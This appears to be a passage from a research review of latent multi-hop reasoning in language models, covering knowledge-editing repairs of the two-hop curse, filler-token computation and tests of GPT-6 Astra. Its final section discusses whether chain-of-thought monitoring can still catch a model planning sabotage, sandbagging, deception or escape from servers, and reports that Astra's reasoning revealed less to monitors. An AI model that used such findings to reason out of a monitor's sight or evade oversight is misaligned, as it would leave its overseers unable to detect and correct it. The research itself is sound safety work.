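Here *s* is the subject (Yulia Lipnitskaya), *o* is the new entity (Latvia) and *d*(*s*) is a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya". *h*_t is the edited model's state at the end of that phrase at layer *t*, and *e*_t is the original model's state when it reads "Latvia" in the neutral sentence. The penalty is zero when the two states are identical. Shi set *t* to the layer where reading ends, which is layer 24 for Qwen.

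A similar penalty, *L*_keep, discourages changes to the bridge states of a few other people, so that the model does not come to represent them all as Latvian. The full loss is *L* = *L*_LM + *w*(*L*_read + *L*_keep), where *L*_LM is the ordinary loss and *w* is 3. The training includes no two-hop questions.

The table compares the share of two-hop questions answered correctly with LEGIBLE, ordinary fine-tuning and CaKE. CaKE is an editing method that adds practice questions, written by another language model, to teach reasoning with the new fact.

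| | 213 MQuAKE questions, Qwen 2.5 7B | Semi-synthetic questions, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| CaKE | 0.27 | – |
| LEGIBLE | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| For comparison | 0.54 with the model's original facts | 0.67 when the question names the real thing |

On MQuAKE, Qwen composed its edited facts more often than its original ones. The scoring is generous, since it accepts the right answer anywhere in the output and on either of two forms of the question. Under a stricter rule that also rejects any output naming the bridge or the old answer, the scores fall to 0.50 for LEGIBLE and 0.35 for the original facts. LEGIBLE also scored 0.69 on questions that repeated none of its training phrases, so the model had not simply learned particular wordings.

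The choice of target matters. When Shi kept everything else the same but trained the bridge toward the model's input vector for the name, accuracy was no better than with ordinary fine-tuning. Fu and colleagues had used that kind of vector to repair a looped network. The results probably differ because a looped network starts its second pass at the first layer, which takes input vectors, while an ordinary network does the second look-up in later layers, where the name has already been partly processed.

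Across 18 methods and variants on Qwen, accuracy correlated strongly with the share of layers 2–24 in which the bridge state was closer to the new entity than to the old one (*r* = 0.95). This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that small networks begin to combine facts when their states for the same entity become interchangeable.

Results from AlphaEdit, one of the editing methods, also support Feng and colleagues' finding about layers. AlphaEdit writes new facts into early layers, at the subject's name. After these edits, Qwen correctly answered 58% of two-hop questions when only the first fact was new, but 9% when only the second was new.

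### Other explanations and remedies

*KELE*, another knowledge-editing method, is based on the hypothesis that remnants of the old fact make the model return to its old answer. Some errors fit this hypothesis. After an edit that changed gelato's country of origin to Portugal, the fine-tuned Qwen still answered Rome when asked for the capital of the country gelato comes from. But the models had no old facts about the fictional people in the semi-synthetic test and still missed most of those questions, so remnants cannot be the whole explanation.

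Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, argue that fine-tuning stores facts in early or late layers, while multi-step reasoning depends on the middle ones. They taught models facts from biomedical and academic databases. The models could recall few of these facts beforehand, so both hops were mostly new, although the names were real. Qwen 2.5 7B learned nearly all the biomedical facts but correctly answered only 12% of the questions that chained two of them.

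The researchers then copied the state at the subject's name from one layer to another within the same model. With the best pair of layers, accuracy rose to 50%, compared with 19% when they copied a state from an unrelated fact. The 50% is an upper bound, because they chose the layers by checking which ones led to the right answer. The improvement still shows that some of the information was present but at the wrong layer.

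However, Qwen got only 39% of these questions right with CoT. Balesni and colleagues' models did well on the invented couples when they could write out their reasoning, so they failed only when they had to combine the facts without doing so. Many of the failures that Dai and colleagues measured may have a different cause, since Qwen could not use the facts reliably even with CoT.

The remedy from Dai's group, LRSD, trains the state at the subject's name halfway through the network to match the state three-quarters of the way through. This nearly doubled two-hop accuracy in two small Qwen models and raised it by about a fifth in two small Llama models. On Shi's 213 questions, Qwen scored 0.23 with LRSD, lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. Shi thinks LRSD moves a state to the right place, but not the state that the second look-up reads. Shi tested it with one new fact and a different training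 procedure, so this result does not refute the gains that Dai's group found with two new facts.

BRACE, which Tang and colleagues published in 2026, changes the training text instead. It describes the bridge the same way in both facts, for instance as "the Japanese automotive manufacturer Toyota", to give the model a more consistent representation of it. In Shi's test, Qwen scored 0.36 with BRACE, slightly better than with ordinary fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues designed the method for two new facts, and Shi had to adapt it to one, so this comparison doesn't show how well it works in its intended setting either.

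### Does LEGIBLE lift the curse?

Shi's claim to have lifted the curse is largely justified for semi-synthetic questions. With LEGIBLE, Llama reached 49% out of a possible 67% and improved on 17 of the 18 sets of facts. On the MQuAKE questions, Qwen 2.5 14B scored 0.38 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.78 with LEGIBLE, so model size alone does not produce the same gain.

The repair also damages related facts: after an edit, Qwen correctly answered only 66% of the questions about other subjects of the same relation that it had answered correctly before. Ordinary fine-tuning did worse, at 42%, but the repair still loses about a third of these answers, so it is not yet a safe way to update a model.

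The claim does not extend to the two-hop curse in the strict sense, because Shi did not test a chain of two invented facts. The semi-synthetic benchmark links fictional people to real things, and so does an additional test in which LEGIBLE raised Qwen's accuracy from 8% to 34%. Another test in the appendices adds an invented relation, "holiday destination", but asks about real places. In all three tests, the bridge is something the model knew before training.

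LEGIBLE depends on this knowledge. Its target is the original model's state when reading the bridge's name. For Latvia, later layers can use that state to find the capital or the language. For the invented spouse Hay, the original model has only the state for an ordinary English word, which it has never had to connect with a birthplace. If one taught the model where Hay was born and then took the target from the updated model, the later layers still might not be able to retrieve the birthplace, since Zhang and colleagues' small network failed on new second facts even with an interchangeable bridge state.

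Shi also applied LEGIBLE to facts that Qwen already knew, without adding any information. Shi then asked the model two-hop questions that used each fact's bridge but a second relation it had not been trained on. Accuracy rose from 75% to 89%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences lowered it to 57%. Pretraining, too, seems to leave some facts in a form that a model can state but not easily use as a first hop.

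## Facts the models already know, and what this means for oversight

Llama 3 8B, which failed on the invented couples, does far better on real facts. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) identified 1,029 two-hop questions from MQuAKE for which the model could recall both facts. It answered 609 (59%) correctly. On the semi-synthetic questions, it had managed about 20% out of a possible 64%. The two tests differ in several ways, but memorisation probably explains part of the gap, because the model can't have memorised answers to questions about invented facts.

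In the 2024 test of nine leading models on real facts, the models gave no correct answers without CoT in more than half of the question categories. They did succeed in others, but Balesni and colleagues had controlled for only some shortcuts, so this test also could not show how much of that success was reasoning. A 2025 study of latent multi-hop reasoning by Sohee Yang and others controlled for shortcuts. Balesni's group cites it as evidence that memorised answers explain most, though not all, of what models get right without CoT.

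### Questions that nobody has written down

Around the start of 2026, Ryan Greenblatt published *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, which tests models on real facts that have no natural connection. One question is "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86, and then that element 86 is radon. Greenblatt counted an answer as wrong if the model wrote out any steps first.

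A web page about Tesla is unlikely to mention radon, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the pair. Guessing doesn't help much either, because Greenblatt chose question templates with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time, and did the same for the intermediate steps. The dataset also avoids phrases that work almost as names, such as "the 17th US president". That phrase appears with Andrew Johnson's name so often that a question about the 17th president's birthday would be closer to one hop than two.

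Claude Opus 4.5 could recall 99.7% of the single facts and correctly answered 96.8% of the full questions when it could reason in writing. Its errors without written reasoning therefore come almost entirely from having to combine the facts silently. The table shows results for two other models, with and without filler (the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question).

| | Two hops | Two hops, with filler | Three hops | Three hops, with filler |
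|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |

GPT-4, a much older model, scored 9.7% on two hops and 3.9% on three. Guessing can score up to 5%, so the three-hop results for GPT-4 and Opus 4 are almost no evidence of three-hop reasoning, but Gemini's 34% is far too high to come from guessing. On four hops, every model scored at or near chance.

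The difficulty seems to come more from doing look-ups one after another than from how many there are. Greenblatt also asked models to add two numbers from memory, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which Euler died. Models can look up both numbers at the same time, and Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of these questions right. When it had to name the element whose atomic number equals the sum, which adds one more look-up at the end, its accuracy fell to 7.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89% to 36%.

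Google offers no way to switch off Gemini's reasoning, so Greenblatt started the model's answer for it and marked any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. Some reasoning might still have happened without being reported, and Greenblatt put the chance that this seriously inflated the results at a bit less than 10%. Gemini's chance-level score on four-hop questions supports that estimate, since a model that was writing out its steps should have done well on those too.

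A bigger limitation is the small number of templates. Many of the chains run through a number, and most end in an element, a US state or an award winner. Scores also depend heavily on the choice of facts. On a subset that Greenblatt expected to be better known, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini's fell from 60% to 53%. There is therefore no reason to expect Gemini to score 60% on chains of other facts.

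### What a model does with filler

Counting to 300 helps the model, even though the numbers contain no information about Tesla or radon, because a transformer does computation at every token. At each layer, a token can use what earlier tokens have computed in the layers below, so 300 extra tokens give the model 300 more places to look something up or hold a result. They don't make the network any deeper, and they don't carry a result back to the first layer as a written "Hay" does.

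This ability seems to be recent. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) surveys earlier work and reports that older commercial models gained nothing when researchers replaced their CoT with dots, and that small transformers learned to use dots only after special training. Brauer and her co-authors found that filler helped two large models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, whose internals they could examine because the models are open. On two-hop questions, such as asking for the last letter of the capital of Haryana, an Indian state, filler raised DeepSeek's accuracy from 61% to 70% and Kimi's from 69% to 75%. Filler placed before the question did not help, as one would expect if the computation at the extra tokens has to draw on the question to be useful.

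The researchers then used the logit lens to see what the models were computing at the dots. When DeepSeek had to add the atomic numbers of two elements, the first number was readable at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers were usually still readable but the sum was missing, so the model had found the facts but failed to combine them.

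To check that the model was using this information, Brauer and colleagues paired questions like "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" so that both added the same number to a different fact. They copied the model's stored states at the dots from the first question into the second. With 100 dots, the answer to the first question rose from about 96th place to 11th in the model's ranking of possible answers to the second. In 13% of cases, the model gave that answer. The states at the dots clearly affect the result, but the low percentage suggests that the model also relies on what it computes elsewhere.

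### GPT-6 Astra

The newest results on real facts are from September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* compared the model with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 handwritten prompts, running each at least 20 times. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any of the answers.

One group of questions asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor is the one after whom a certain capital's airport is named, and the versions differ in how they identify the capital:

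| How the question identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Surnames have few letters, so guessing is easier here than in Greenblatt's dataset. But all four versions have the same answer, so a model that always guessed the same element would score the same on each. Astra's accuracy falls as the chain grows, which looks more like reasoning that fails partway through. Subramani estimates Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for Sol.

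This test is much less systematic than Greenblatt's. Asking one question 50 times measures how reliably a model answers that question, not how well it answers similar ones. A model may also skip a step, such as by going from Ulm to the Danube without working out which of Ulm's rivers is the longest. Still, Subramani had just made up many of the questions, so Astra almost certainly hadn't seen those in training. It did at least as well as Sol on all 24.

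Subramani suspects that looped layers, which also helped the small networks of Zhang and colleagues, explain Astra's improvement, but there is little evidence for this. Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, treats the architecture as a rumour, and Subramani reports that OpenAI attributes the gain to a more intelligent model. Subramani fairly objects that greater intelligence is not a mechanism, but nobody has yet compared Astra with an otherwise identical model without loops.

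### One hop after another?

Accuracy alone can't show whether a model finds the bridge entity on its way to an answer. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it named the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that it used two-hop reasoning, from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and at the same time a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced the model's internal representation of Texas with that of California, it answered "Sacramento", which showed that its answer depended on the state.

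This suggests that early layers find the bridge and later layers find the answer. Liu and colleagues tested this idea on longer chains from MQuAKE. They inserted the model's internal state at one word into an unrelated prompt and had the model continue the text to see which entities it would name. They recorded the earliest layer at which each entity could be read this way.

On two-hop questions, the bridge became readable in Llama 3 8B before the answer, as expected. The bridge was readable at the question's subject from layer 4.6 on average, and the answer at the end of the question from layer 10.1. On four-hop questions, the final answer was readable from layer 4.2, before even the first bridge, which was readable from layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. They propose that early layers recall many loosely associated facts at once, including some from late in the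 chain, and that attention in deeper layers selects the relevant ones.

The inversion rules out a strict sequence of look-ups as a general account, but it may not tell us much about reasoning. MQuAKE's questions link real facts that often appear together, without the precautions in Greenblatt's dataset. An answer that is readable before the facts it depends on may simply be one the model associates with the question's wording, as Haiku associated Dallas with Austin. Liu's group tested only Llama and the older GPT-J-6B, and found that early recall of this kind influenced the answer more in the weaker model and on longer chains. One would expect a model to fall back on association in those cases.

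### Can people still rely on written reasoning?

Developers and researchers want to know about latent reasoning because many of them hope to oversee AI systems by reading their CoT. The 2024 results seemed to support this approach. Sabotaging a project or deceiving a supervisor takes many steps of reasoning. If a model cannot combine two facts without writing out its reasoning, it will have to put such a plan into text, where a person or another model can read it.

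The argument holds only if the weakness is general, but models can now chain two or three unrelated facts silently. A weaker version might still hold, since every model in Greenblatt's test failed at four hops, but Astra has already gone further on Subramani's questions. It is also unclear how many hops a harmful plan would need. Subramani guesses that simple sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) takes three at most, and that escaping from a company's servers takes many.

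An AI agent's work is also easier than trivia in one respect, because the agent has less to recall. When it edits code, it usually has the code, its instructions and the error messages in its prompt. Even Llama 3 8B could combine two invented facts when both were in the prompt. Opus 4.5 answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly, and more than 75% of the four-hop ones, when Greenblatt gave it tables with the facts for each hop and repeated the problem. Brauer and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3 solved 31% of small systems of equations without CoT and 61% with filler. Those questions also contained everything the model needed.

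A model that scores low on trivia may therefore still be able to reason silently about what is in its prompt. The tables don't prove that it can, because following them only takes matching one string to the next, which is much simpler than planning. Trivia also doesn't closely resemble the facts that a scheming model would have to recall. One reader asked Greenblatt when such a model would need to combine facts it had never seen together. Greenblatt replied that the relevant information would probably be missing from the prompt at the most important moments, but that its pieces would be much more closely associated than Tesla and radon.

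For reasons like these, Balesni and colleagues came to advise against using two-hop questions as a proxy for how well monitoring works. They recommend testing monitoring directly, by giving agents whole tasks while another model reads their CoT and looks for misbehaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests close to this. Monitors that could read the CoT did substantially better than those that saw only the model's actions, so written reasoning is still useful even though models can do without some of it. But Astra's CoT revealed less than Sol's, mostly because it was shorter and often left out evidence the monitor needed, though the gap narrowed at longer lengths.

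Some readers thought Balesni's group had drawn too strong a lesson from a messy result. One argued that basic experiments remain valuable when they reveal how models learn differently from people, as the reversal curse did, and that one disappointing case doesn't mean there are no more such differences to find. An author conceded that the group may have overreacted to unexpected results, but still hesitated to draw conclusions about agents from simple questions tested on models much weaker than the best ones.

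Results from Astra lend this objection some support. Tests on whole tasks showed that its CoT had become less informative, and simpler tests without CoT point to a likely reason. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without CoT, Astra can solve half of competition mathematics problems that take people 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute warned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a similar estimate of 15 to 40 minutes across a wider range of tasks. However, Astra scored close to the maximum on the real benchmarks, so the estimate depends on adding ten imaginary harder ones and assuming Astra would score zero on them. Neither estimate carries over to chains of facts. Subramani points out that Astra still fails questions that a person who knew the facts could answer in under two minutes.

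Basic experiments may also provide a way to monitor reasoning that models don't write down. Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to extract words at the filler tokens, then had a language model pick out the likely intermediate results. It recovered 82–94% of them without being given the right answers. However, the tasks broke down neatly into steps, which a plan to deceive someone might not, and the method requires access to the model's internal states.
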